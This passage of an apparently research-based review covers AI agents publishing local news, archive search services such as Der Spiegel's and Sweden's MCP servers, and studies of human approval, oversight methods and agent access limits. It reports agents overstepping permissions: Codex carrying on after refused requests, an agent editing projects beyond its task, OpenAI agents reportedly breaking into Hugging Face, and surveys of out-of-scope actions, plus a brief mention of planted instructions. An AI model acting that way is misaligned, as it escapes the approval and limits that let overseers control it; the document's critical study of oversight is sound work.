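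Readers can challenge a story, and the site promises a reply within 48 hours. Salmeri decides whether to correct it, withdraw it or reject the complaint. "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct," he told the Reuters Institute, according to Abu-Fadel. This is a safeguard, and he is right not to let the agents judge complaints about themselves. But most readers see a story on the day it appears, so a correction two days later will miss many of them. The process also depends on readers recognising that a story is wrong.

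The site has published four corrections, including one after the system misinterpreted a fact-check. Without the number of stories, it is unclear whether four is many or few. Salmeri calls the model experimental.

#### Moj Kraj: a score decides

Moj Kraj ("my area"), founded by the software engineer Tihomir Jauk, covers more than 124 Croatian localities that larger news organizations often neglect. It monitors over 2,000 sources, including municipal websites, utility companies, and traffic and weather notices. Automated tests score each draft on accuracy, language, tone and neutrality. Of about 100 drafts a day, 20 to 30 score high enough for publication.

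That is a strict filter, but without an error rate it is as hard to judge as the managers' reviews at BNY. Many of the sources are official notices, which are simple to summarize, so the published stories may contain few mistakes. But a story with a neutral tone can still mislead residents, for example by giving the wrong date for a water shutoff.

At four minutes a story, a person could read the 25 stories Moj Kraj publishes each day in an hour and 40 minutes. For a site this size, leaving out human review is therefore a choice about cost and convenience rather than a necessity.

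#### Tucson and Montreal: review at very small newsrooms

Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, sorts stories by risk, much as Dayos does with its IT requests. Agents publish routine summaries of news feeds, but the founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about town hall meetings. He says these drafts are about 90% ready. The figure is hard to interpret, because the remaining 10% could be a few clumsy sentences or a misreported vote.

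Journal Métro has the strictest rule of the five, since Robichaud verifies every AI draft. He is the outlet's only human hire, so all the checking depends on his time and attention.

#### Sites where nobody answers

Some sites that publish without review, such as Redazione Zero, give readers someone to complain to, but others don't. WIRED describes a local news operation whose owner, Carrasco, gives his AI reporters names and personalities but keeps his own name off the stories.

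We-News, a site from a Hong Kong company, began distributing automated news in Italy in 2026. It had no journalists, and it lacked the responsible editor and court registration that Italian press law requires. Italy's Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, asked the communications regulator and the justice ministry to penalize it. Key4biz's *We-News, il sito fatto solo con l'AI* argues that European law requires explicit professional supervision of AI and would therefore forbid the site even if it had a responsible editor. But Article 50 of the EU AI Act would let We-News publish unreviewed text if it disclosed the use of AI, so the Order's case under Italian press law looks stronger.

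Sites that appear to review their stories are the hardest to judge. Model Republic, a publication of the nonprofit Midas Project, investigated The Wire, a US site that had published 94 articles in under four months without naming any editors. Model Republic classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and linked the site to a consulting firm central to OpenAI's political lobbying. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *موقع يهاجم منتقدي الذكاء الاصطناعي... تديره الروبوتات*, AI flagged the problems in each article and suggested the fixes. An average of 44 seconds passed between the first fix and the last, and a person or a program pressed "publish" about ten seconds later. Even if a person pressed it, that click alone would not qualify the site for Article 50's exemption for readers in the EU, because a person or company must also hold editorial responsibility.

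## Archives: who lets agents search them, and on what terms

Publishers have been quicker to open their archives to agents than to let agents publish. An archive is a fairly safe place to begin because an agent that only reads old articles can't change them, and most of the material has already been published. New York Times journalists use agents to search 175 years of the paper's coverage. Publishers are more careful when the agent belongs to another company, which might copy the whole collection. National archives and libraries also hold records about living people. The AI tools they have described mostly transcribe, describe or search records.

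### Past coverage for a publisher's own journalists

In 2025 The Independent, a British news site, converted its 40-year archive of articles and pictures into data that an AI system can search by meaning. A search for "hospital waiting lists" can then find an article about "delays to surgery", even if the two share no words. The site used this data to build an in-house agent for its journalists. Christian Broughton, The Independent's chief executive, told a Press Gazette event that the agent can point out that the site has written about a subject before, show what it said and suggest some of it as context for the new article, leaving the journalist to accept or refuse.

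This is close to level 2 in the invoice example, and the most likely mistake is an outdated fact. For example, the agent might offer a sentence from 2014 saying that police were investigating a company director. If the police dropped the case a year later, a journalist in a hurry could accept a sentence that was accurate when The Independent published it but is now badly misleading. Checking the 2014 article would not reveal the problem. The agent would also have to look for later coverage, and Press Gazette does not report whether it does.

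Broughton also said that editors who make full use of The Independent's AI tools are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't. That figure covers all the tools, and he didn't say how it was calculated. Some of the difference may be due to the jobs people do, since editors who oversee The Independent's AI-summarized news service probably use more of the tools than an investigative reporter does.

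Other publishers have built similar tools because their archives are hard to use. At The Philadelphia Inquirer, newer stories are in the publishing system and older ones are in a separate print archive with a different login. Chivers (2025), in *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*, explains that reporters had to guess at dates and retry searches with slightly different keywords. The paper built an AI research assistant called Dewey to help. JournalismAI's *From archive to knowledge assistant* reports that the Indonesian publisher Tempo uses AI to tag and search its archive but leaves editorial decisions to people.

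### TIME's agent for readers

TIME launched an archive agent for the public in 2025, built with the AI company Scale AI. It answers questions and produces summaries and audio briefs from about 750,000 items in the magazine's 102-year archive, and it can translate them into 13 languages. Axios' *Time launches new AI agent* reports that the agent does not use the open web and had no memory at launch, though TIME planned to add it for logged-in readers.

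Both limits make the agent safer. Outsiders can't plant instructions for it on a web page, and it has no stored history of readers' questions to reveal. But it can still summarize TIME's articles badly, and readers get the answer before an editor could check it. An article from the 1930s may also contain views that TIME would never print today, so the agent has to present them as views from that time.

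### Nine and Reuters: the customer brings the agent

Some publishers instead supply an MCP server and let customers connect their own agents. Reuters built one for agents in the newsrooms that buy its journalism. Nick Tattersall, its executive editor, described a journalist writing a breaking story while an agent in the background searches Reuters's live feeds and archive for pictures, video and data.

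Nine, an Australian publisher, is piloting a server for corporate subscribers. It covers The Australian Financial Review, The Sydney Morning Herald, The Age, Brisbane Times and WAtoday, and Nine plans a wider commercial launch through 2027, according to iTnews. Each customer must log in, so Nine can identify who is using its journalism. The US publisher Politico is testing a similar service for its energy subscribers, and the financial data companies LSEG and FactSet already sell access this way.

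Nine has not disclosed the price, which AI products the pilot supports, whether agents receive full articles or excerpts, or whether customers may store the articles in their own systems. Storage matters most for Nine's control over its articles. After Nine corrects an article, an agent that searches the server gets the corrected version, but an agent that searches an older copy repeats the error. Nine can cancel a customer's login, but it would have to rely on the contract to get stored copies deleted.

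### Der Spiegel and the Nazi Party membership files

Since October 21, 2026, anyone with a free account at the German news magazine Der Spiegel has been able to search the Nazi Party's membership files through ChatGPT or Claude. The magazine's MCP server supplies index cards and the original scans, and the chatbot can use dozens of Spiegel articles for context (Langer 2026, *How Der Spiegel brings the Nazi party membership files into ChatGPT*). By then, paying readers had been able to use the search tool on Der Spiegel's own site for about six months (Thaidigsmann 2026, *Beim »Spiegel« kann man jetzt mit der Nazi-Kartei chatten*).

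The US National Archives put the cards online in March, and anyone can browse them for free without registering, as DW's *Were Grandma and Grandpa Nazis?* (2026) explains. Finding a card is slow because a successful search often leads to a document of several thousand microfilm pages, according to taz's *NSDAP-Datenbanken von Spiegel und Zeit*. Several German publishers therefore used AI to turn the scans into searchable databases. Ole Reissmann, Der Spiegel's head of AI, told Langer that MCP services like this one work only with really good data that isn't on the open web. In this case the images are on the open web, and Der Spiegel adds the searchable text and its own journalism.

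Der Spiegel decides what its server returns and could disconnect it, but OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answer. Langer says Der Spiegel "can't prompt" that model. A chatbot could therefore leave out a warning that the magazine considers essential.

Warnings are especially important here because so many cards are missing. About 10.2 million Germans belonged to the Nazi Party between 1925 and 1945 (Arens 2026, *Schluss mit Familienlegenden*). The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which built its own search tool, extracted details of nearly eight million members (*Wie wir die NSDAP-Akten ausgewertet haben*). More than one member in five would be missing from that database even if the AI had read every card perfectly. If a family thought a grandfather was as likely to have joined as not, and a search found nothing, the chance that he was a member would still be about 18%,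 so a chatbot that answered "he was not a member" would be overstating the evidence.

The AI also misreads some cards, many of which are faded or filled in by hand. Süddeutsche Zeitung's developers and data journalists ran technical quality and plausibility tests on the results. Such tests can catch an implausible birth year like 1983, but not a one-letter error that turns one real surname into another.

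### The Guardian's concerns

Abu-Fadel reports that Chris Moran, head of editorial innovation at The Guardian, has concerns about opening a publisher's internal archive directly to outside AI platforms, but doesn't give his reasons. Moran's comments about chatbots for readers suggest one. "We're not going to die if we don't build a chatbot tomorrow," he said. The Guardian did not want to risk a chatbot misrepresenting its journalism and undermining readers' trust, according to Digiday's *Why The Guardian’s first reader-facing AI product isn’t a chatbot*.

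The same risk would be harder to manage on an outside platform, because The Guardian could test its own chatbot and withdraw it after a bad answer but could not do this with ChatGPT. The newspaper's caution doesn't extend to all AI in archives, since Abu-Fadel lists The Guardian among the publishers that have applied AI to archives or document collections.

The Guardian has also restricted access to copies of its articles in the Wayback Machine, where the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves web pages. After finding the library's bots among the most frequent visitors to its site, The Guardian withdrew its individual articles to keep AI companies from extracting them in bulk, according to Clubic's *Internet Archive se meurt*. The New York Times also blocked the library. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, examined 1,167 news sites in late 2025 and found that 241, about one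 in five, barred at least one Internet Archive bot.

The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026) calls the publishers' concerns about AI scraping "unfounded". That is too strong, because Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, has said that some companies sent it tens of thousands of requests a second to extract text. Publishers also have a commercial reason to block free access to articles they hope to license.

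Blocking the library also harms journalism. Graham said a senior researcher at the Times had thanked him for the Wayback Machine because it held material that the paper couldn't find in its own archives. If publishers block the library, future reporters will have to rely on each publisher to preserve its own work.

### The US National Archives

In November 2025, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) opened "The American Story", an exhibit that uses AI to recommend items from more than 2 million records based on topics visitors choose. Archivists selected the records and used AI to help catalog them. "We're not doing anything generative," said John McCarthy of Cortina, the firm that supplied the technology, in Newsmax's *National Archives Launches AI-Powered Guide Through US History* (2026).

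His statement applies to the exhibit, but elsewhere NARA does use AI to generate text. Its inventory of AI uses includes a tool that helps staff write catalog descriptions and a pilot that summarizes topics and extracts names from digital objects. NARA had also tried searching by meaning, with AI-generated summaries of the results (Reilly, 2024, *Testing and Evaluation of AI-Driven Search and AI-Assisted Description*).

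These systems search the records or describe them, and none is an agent with write access to them. A wrong description leaves the record intact, but a researcher who relies on the catalog may never find that record. If the AI describes a letter about a land dispute as a letter about farming, almost nobody looking for land disputes will open it.

NARA (2025) requires a person to review everything its staff's AI assistant generates, and forbids staff to give the assistant classified or sensitive data. NARA also lists "Archivists in the Loop" among its AI strategies. But the same review rule would be impossible to apply to the description pilot, which is meant to make billions of objects searchable without years of manual work. Reviewing a billion descriptions at one minute each would take more than 8,000 people a full year. NARA would have to check a sample and concentrate on the collections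 where a mistake would do the most harm.

### The Library of Congress, the Smithsonian and Australia

The Library of Congress lacks a secure platform for running AI on confidential material. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, asked senators for $5.4 million in the 2027 budget to build one, saying that staff had hit a "roadblock" without it, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. One planned use is summarizing bills. Members of Congress had introduced more than 14,000 in the current session, and 12 people write the summaries. This drafting work would not require permission to change the library's collections.

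The library's holdings are also relevant to Revolution Crossroads, a Smithsonian project that uses AI to find connections among about 10,000 objects from 1770 to 1810 and, eventually, records at other institutions. It has linked a silver creamer in the Smithsonian's collection to a silversmith who advertised a similar one in newspapers around 1774. Becky Kobberod, the Smithsonian's chief digital officer, said in Boston 25 News' *How the Smithsonian is using AI to connect artifacts* that trained historians review the data and that the project uses none of the current frontier models. She said a historian may know that what looks like a person's name is a nickname or a generic term.

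The National Archives of Australia goes further and rules out AI in any decision-making or interaction with the public. Its staff use AI to transcribe documents, summarize those already open to the public, and improve descriptions. None of these uses involves an agent with write access either.

### Sweden's server for outside agents

The Swedish National Archives has done what the Australian archive rules out. From September to the end of 2026, it is testing an MCP server that lets ChatGPT, Claude and another assistant, Vibe, search its collections for researchers. *Data Sources & Coverage*, part of the server's documentation, sets out how much they can reach:

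| Material | Amount | What an assistant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog entries | More than 2 million | Search titles, names, places and dates |
| Page images | About 73 million | Link to them for the researcher to view |
| AI-transcribed pages | About 1.6 million, mostly court records from the 17th and 18th centuries | Search the full text |

The number of transcribed pages is only about 2% of the number of page images. Church records, estate inventories and military records, which family historians often need, are usually cataloged but not transcribed. An assistant that searches the text for an ancestor and finds nothing has therefore searched very little of the archive, and a researcher may not realize this unless the assistant says so.

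The documented tools can search and browse records but not change them, so the assistants have read-only access. The setup instructions give a web address without a password, which is reasonable for public material but makes it hard for the archive to tell one researcher's assistant from another's. The software can log its use, but *ra-mcp*, the project's main documentation page, lists logging as off by default. The archive may have turned it on for its own server.

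That server's address is on Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. An intruder would gain little from copying public records, but could do more damage by altering the server's responses to supply false records to every connected assistant.

The archive publishes no accuracy rate for its transcriptions, but it warns that an exact search for "Stockholm" will miss a page where the software read "Stockholn". It recommends a "fuzzy" search, which also accepts words one letter off. If, for example, the software misread 3% of letters at random, it would get all nine letters of "Stockholm" right only 76% of the time, so an exact search would miss about a quarter of the mentions. Allowing one wrong letter would raise the share found to 97%. Fuzzy search works less well on short names, because a search for "Berg" also returns "Borg".

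The assistant usually chooses how to search, so the researcher depends on it to use the fuzzy option. The archive is collecting feedback through a survey and interviews, which should reveal confusing tools and invented quotations but not missed pages, as with the Times's duplicate filter. A better test would be to take a few hundred pages that archivists have transcribed by hand and count how many the assistants can find.

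### Provenance, privacy and closed records

Archivists care about a record's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it reached the archive. The Nazi Party's membership cards show why. Near the end of the war, party leaders ordered the files destroyed, but the manager of a paper mill near Munich hid them. The US Army then took them to Berlin, according to udn's *德媒運用AI打造檢索平台 助民眾瞭解家族納粹史*. Anyone who knows this history will expect gaps in the files, but a chatbot's answer can make the cards look like a complete list of members.

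Provenance also helps a reader judge what a card proves. The historian Martin Clemens Winter warned families not to draw conclusions from a name without considering the period and the person's circumstances. A card shows that someone joined, but not what they did. Links to the original scan help researchers check the transcription, but they need other sources for the historical context.

Privacy is a stronger reason for caution, because an archive cannot take back what it has disclosed. NARA keeps sensitive data away from its staff assistant, and the Library of Congress wants its own platform partly to protect privacy. The questions can be sensitive too, as with the Times's Epstein searches. If someone asks ChatGPT about a grandfather's party membership, the question goes to OpenAI as well as to Der Spiegel.

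Archives also keep some records closed for a fixed time. In Germany, files about a person generally stay closed until 10 years after death, or 100 years after birth if the date of death is uncertain. The youngest people who could have joined the Nazi Party were born in 1927, so the government says the German Federal Archives cannot put all the party's membership cards online before 2028. Until then, people must apply in writing and usually wait a long time for an answer, according to taz.

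The Federal Archives holds the paper cards, but the US National Archives, which is not subject to German privacy law, kept microfilm copies when it returned them. Stefan Kornelius, the German government's spokesperson, said the Federal Archives also faces tighter legal limits on using AI than the media do. German law therefore restricts the archive that holds the originals, while a German magazine lets ChatGPT search copies. Some people on the cards could still be alive, since someone who joined at 17 in 1944 would be 99 in 2026.

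## How well human approval and access limits work in practice

Archives mostly avoid the need for approval by giving AI tools read-only access. Companies whose agents can change things usually rely on human approval and on permissions that limit what the agent can reach. These companies don't publicly report how often reviewers catch mistakes, so the evidence on approval comes mainly from research on software developers and from laboratory experiments. Evidence on access limits is thinner, and security companies paid for much of it.

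### How developers answer permission requests

Software developers have had a lot of practice approving agents' actions, because coding agents often ask before they edit files, run commands or connect to other systems. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they respond to these requests, then turned the answers into a survey that 115 people completed. The 107 who had noticed such requests, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the detailed questions about them.

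Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third of all respondents said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own habits.

The interviews help explain why. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancels out the time the agent saves. Another had stopped caring after a run of similar requests. A third said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Scroll limits its AI-assisted output because its editors were tiring in much the same way.

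In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give one access to sensitive data. Checking some actions more carefully is reasonable, but the type of action is only a rough guide to the risk. A small edit to a live configuration file can do more harm than deleting a file that has a backup. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether the user can undo the action.

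They also cite a figure that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. As with the invoice reviewer, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, is better evidence because it included actions that clearly went too far. When 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

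Yan also tested having people write rules in advance, which blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. One likely reason is that participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the same tired person still had to decide.

Refusing a request doesn't always give the user clear control either. One interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. After a while it stopped asking and carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. The access limit worked as configured, but it was much wider than the task required.

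The study by Salerno and colleagues is limited because they recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong feelings about permissions may be overrepresented. They also relied on what participants told them and did not observe anyone at work. A bank employee who approves a bad payment has less chance to learn from the mistake than a developer who approves a bad command, because the developer may see the damage within minutes and the bank employee may not hear about it for weeks.

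### Shaw and Nave's deliberately wrong chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) deliberately had an AI give wrong answers and measured how often people accepted them. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and produced 9,593 answers to reasoning puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

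Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious but wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others consulted one on a little over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

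That figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because many of these people would have made the same mistake without it. Participants with no chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong and 71.0% when it was set to be right. But the 79.8% is more relevant to an approval step, because a reviewer who would have made the agent's mistake can't catch it.

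Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. A company therefore can't learn much about how well its review process works by asking reviewers how confident they are.

In the second experiment (485 people), some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the share of correct answers on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

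In the third experiment (450 people), which aimed to improve these results, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more than half.

In the invoice example, a reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would let 500 wrong payments through in a year, and one who caught 20% would let 2,000 through. At the catch rate from the third experiment, about 1,440 would get through.

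Real reviewers should do better than this on many tasks. Comparing an invoice with a purchase order is easier than solving a puzzle designed to mislead, and a clerk who does it every day has more training than an online volunteer. But it is harder to stay alert for rare errors. The invoice agent is wrong once in 200 invoices, while the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Immediate feedback helped in the third experiment, but a company usually can't give it on real invoices because it doesn't yet know whether the reviewers were right. It could instead add a few deliberately wrong invoices to the queue each day, block their payment, and tell reviewers immediately when they miss one. This would also let the company measure what share of the planted errors reviewers catch.

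Reviewers also need to admit when they can't judge a case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. Those given AI advice were less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. One experiment gave 315 participants six questions each. If the same happens at work, reviewers will pass fewer doubtful cases to a specialist once an agent has offered an answer.

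### READY: finding the least review that is enough

A company that can't review everything has to decide which of an agent's results a person should see. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, published a method for this in September. Most of them work at Scale AI, which built TIME's archive agent and has an interest in companies deploying more agents. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and it works as follows:

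1. The company defines the task, what counts as a success, how often the combined system of agent and reviewers must succeed, and which forms of oversight it is willing to consider.
2. It runs the agent on a set of realistic cases with known answers and records the results.
3. Using one part of those cases, it picks the cheapest form of oversight that meets the target.
4. It freezes that choice and tests it on cases it has held back. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the statistical estimate, and not just the average, reaches the target.

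The fourth step matters because a rule chosen to fit one set of cases usually looks better on those cases than on new ones.

#### The medical example

The paper's example is an audit of patient records. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the scan time and the relevant blood results, apply the clinical standard, and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also states its confidence as a percentage.

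Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on 750 such cases. In the form of oversight they considered, the hospital accepts an answer if the agent's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician, so a higher threshold means more review. They used 375 cases to choose each system's threshold, aiming five points above their 76% target to leave a margin, and tested the thresholds on the other 375.

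Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without any review, but they needed very different amounts of it:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no review (first 375 cases) | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Sent to a clinician (second 375 cases) | 111 (29.6%) | 147 (39.2%) |
| Accepted without review | 264 | 228 |
| Right among those accepted | About 221 (84%) | About 178 (78%) |
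| Estimated success of agent and clinicians together | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower end of the estimate | 82.6% | 79.7% |

The calculation for Sonnet 5 adds the two routes together. The hospital accepts 70.4% of cases and about 83.7% of those are right, while clinicians see 29.6% and get an assumed 90% of those right:

0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

GPT-5.4 needs a third more review than Sonnet 5 because its stated confidence is a poorer guide to its mistakes. When one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4, while chance would give 50%. The two models are equally accurate, so a company that compared them on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

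GLM-5.2 needed a clinician for only 10.9% of cases, and its estimated success rate was 76.2%, just above the target. It still failed the last step because the lower end of the estimate, 72.5%, was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro could qualify only by sending every case to a clinician, because it gave just five different confidence levels across all its answers, too few to separate good answers from bad ones.

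#### The assumption about clinicians

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a clinician would get 90% of them right and stated that every result depends on this assumption. They also calculated the lowest clinician accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

Shaw and Nave's results are a reason to doubt the 90%. If an agent is right on half of the cases it sends for review, and the clinician keeps all of those right answers but corrects only 20% of the wrong ones, the clinician would get 60% of the cases right, and neither system would qualify. If the clinician corrected 42.3% of the wrong answers, the rate in the third experiment, the clinician would get 71% right, enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4. Clinicians are experts and should do better, but the cases they see are the ones the agent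 found hardest. A hospital could reduce the risk by having clinicians reach their own verdict before they see the agent's.

The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time also caps the system's accuracy at 90%, however many cases they review. A hospital would probably want more than 76% accuracy, since at that level almost one audit in four is wrong. To reach 85%, clinicians would have to review more than 90% of cases for every system, which leaves little reason to use the agent.

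READY also requires cases with known answers, which many companies don't have. It is easiest to use when a person accepts or rejects the agent's finished work. If a reviewer steps in partway through, the agent's later actions change, so the company has to rerun the agent for every form of oversight it wants to compare. It must also rerun the agent whenever it changes the model or tools, as BNY would have to do each time it swapped one model for another.

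### Surveys of access limits

None of the research reviewed here tested access limits as directly as Shaw and Nave tested human judgment. Most of the available figures come from surveys of security staff, and the companies behind those surveys sell products meant to fix the problems reported.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Its *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) discloses that Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the work and helped write the questions. Saviynt, which sells software for managing logins, published the *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026) with Cybersecurity Insiders. That report covers 235 security leaders at American and British companies with at least 5,000 employees. The research firm EMA conducted the newest of the three surveys, which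 the security vendor Cequence released around September. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports the EMA survey's figures on agent inventories, and Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports those on permissions.

| Survey | Company behind it | Knowing which agents exist | Limiting access | Unintended actions |
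|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 82% had found unknown agents in the past year | 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope | 65% had an incident involving an agent in the past year |
| Saviynt | Saviynt | 92% lack full visibility of AI logins | 14% have comprehensive policies and enforce them | 47% had seen unintended or unauthorized behavior |
| EMA | Cequence | 47% can't reliably list all their agents | 32.7% give agents only the access they need | 65% had seen agents act out of scope |

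Similar figures in these surveys often measure different things. The two 65% figures describe incidents in one survey and out-of-scope actions in the other, and the two 47% figures are unrelated. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) also reports 47%, as the share of respondents who had a security incident involving an agent. A claim that "nearly half of companies" have had trouble with agents could be based on any of several survey questions.

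The sponsors also tend to choose the most alarming reading of their results. Saviynt's headline is that 86% of security leaders "lack or don't enforce" access policies for AI. That figure includes 36% who have partial policies, 32% who are drafting them and 8% who didn't know. Its definition of AI covers assistants and other applications as well as agents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey of scope violations. Its chief executive, Ben Kliger, said violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions. But 53% said theirs had done so, and many of the others may not have known.

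The more convincing results compare respondents' confidence with what they report doing or finding. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% applied least privilege. In the Token Security survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had found agents they didn't know about. A vendor would find it harder to produce a gap between two answers from the same respondents than to exaggerate how dangerous that gap is.

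Only 34% of organizations in EMA's survey check an agent's permissions at the moment it tries to act, according to Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises trust their AI agents are scoped correctly*. Most set permissions once or review them periodically, so an agent can keep its access after its task ends. About 30% of agent pilots had ended or paused indefinitely, and many of those still had working logins.

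Many limits also depend on human approval. When an agent goes beyond its scope, 38% of respondents in the Token Security survey require a person to approve the action, and 24% only log it. For the 38%, the limit depends on the judgment of the person who answers the request. Amazon's fixed bans on destructive actions don't have this weakness.

These figures don't show whether tighter access leads to fewer incidents. To find out, a survey would have to compare companies that apply least privilege with similar companies that don't. Even then, the result could be misleading, because a company that watches its agents closely will notice more incidents.

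Approval requirements can backfire if approval is slow. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations for its *Reimagine 2026* study, which Markovic (2026) summarizes in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. Some organizations still applied reviews designed for six-month projects, and when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking. Their agents then run unreviewed and unregistered, which may account for some of the unknown agents that security staff keep finding.
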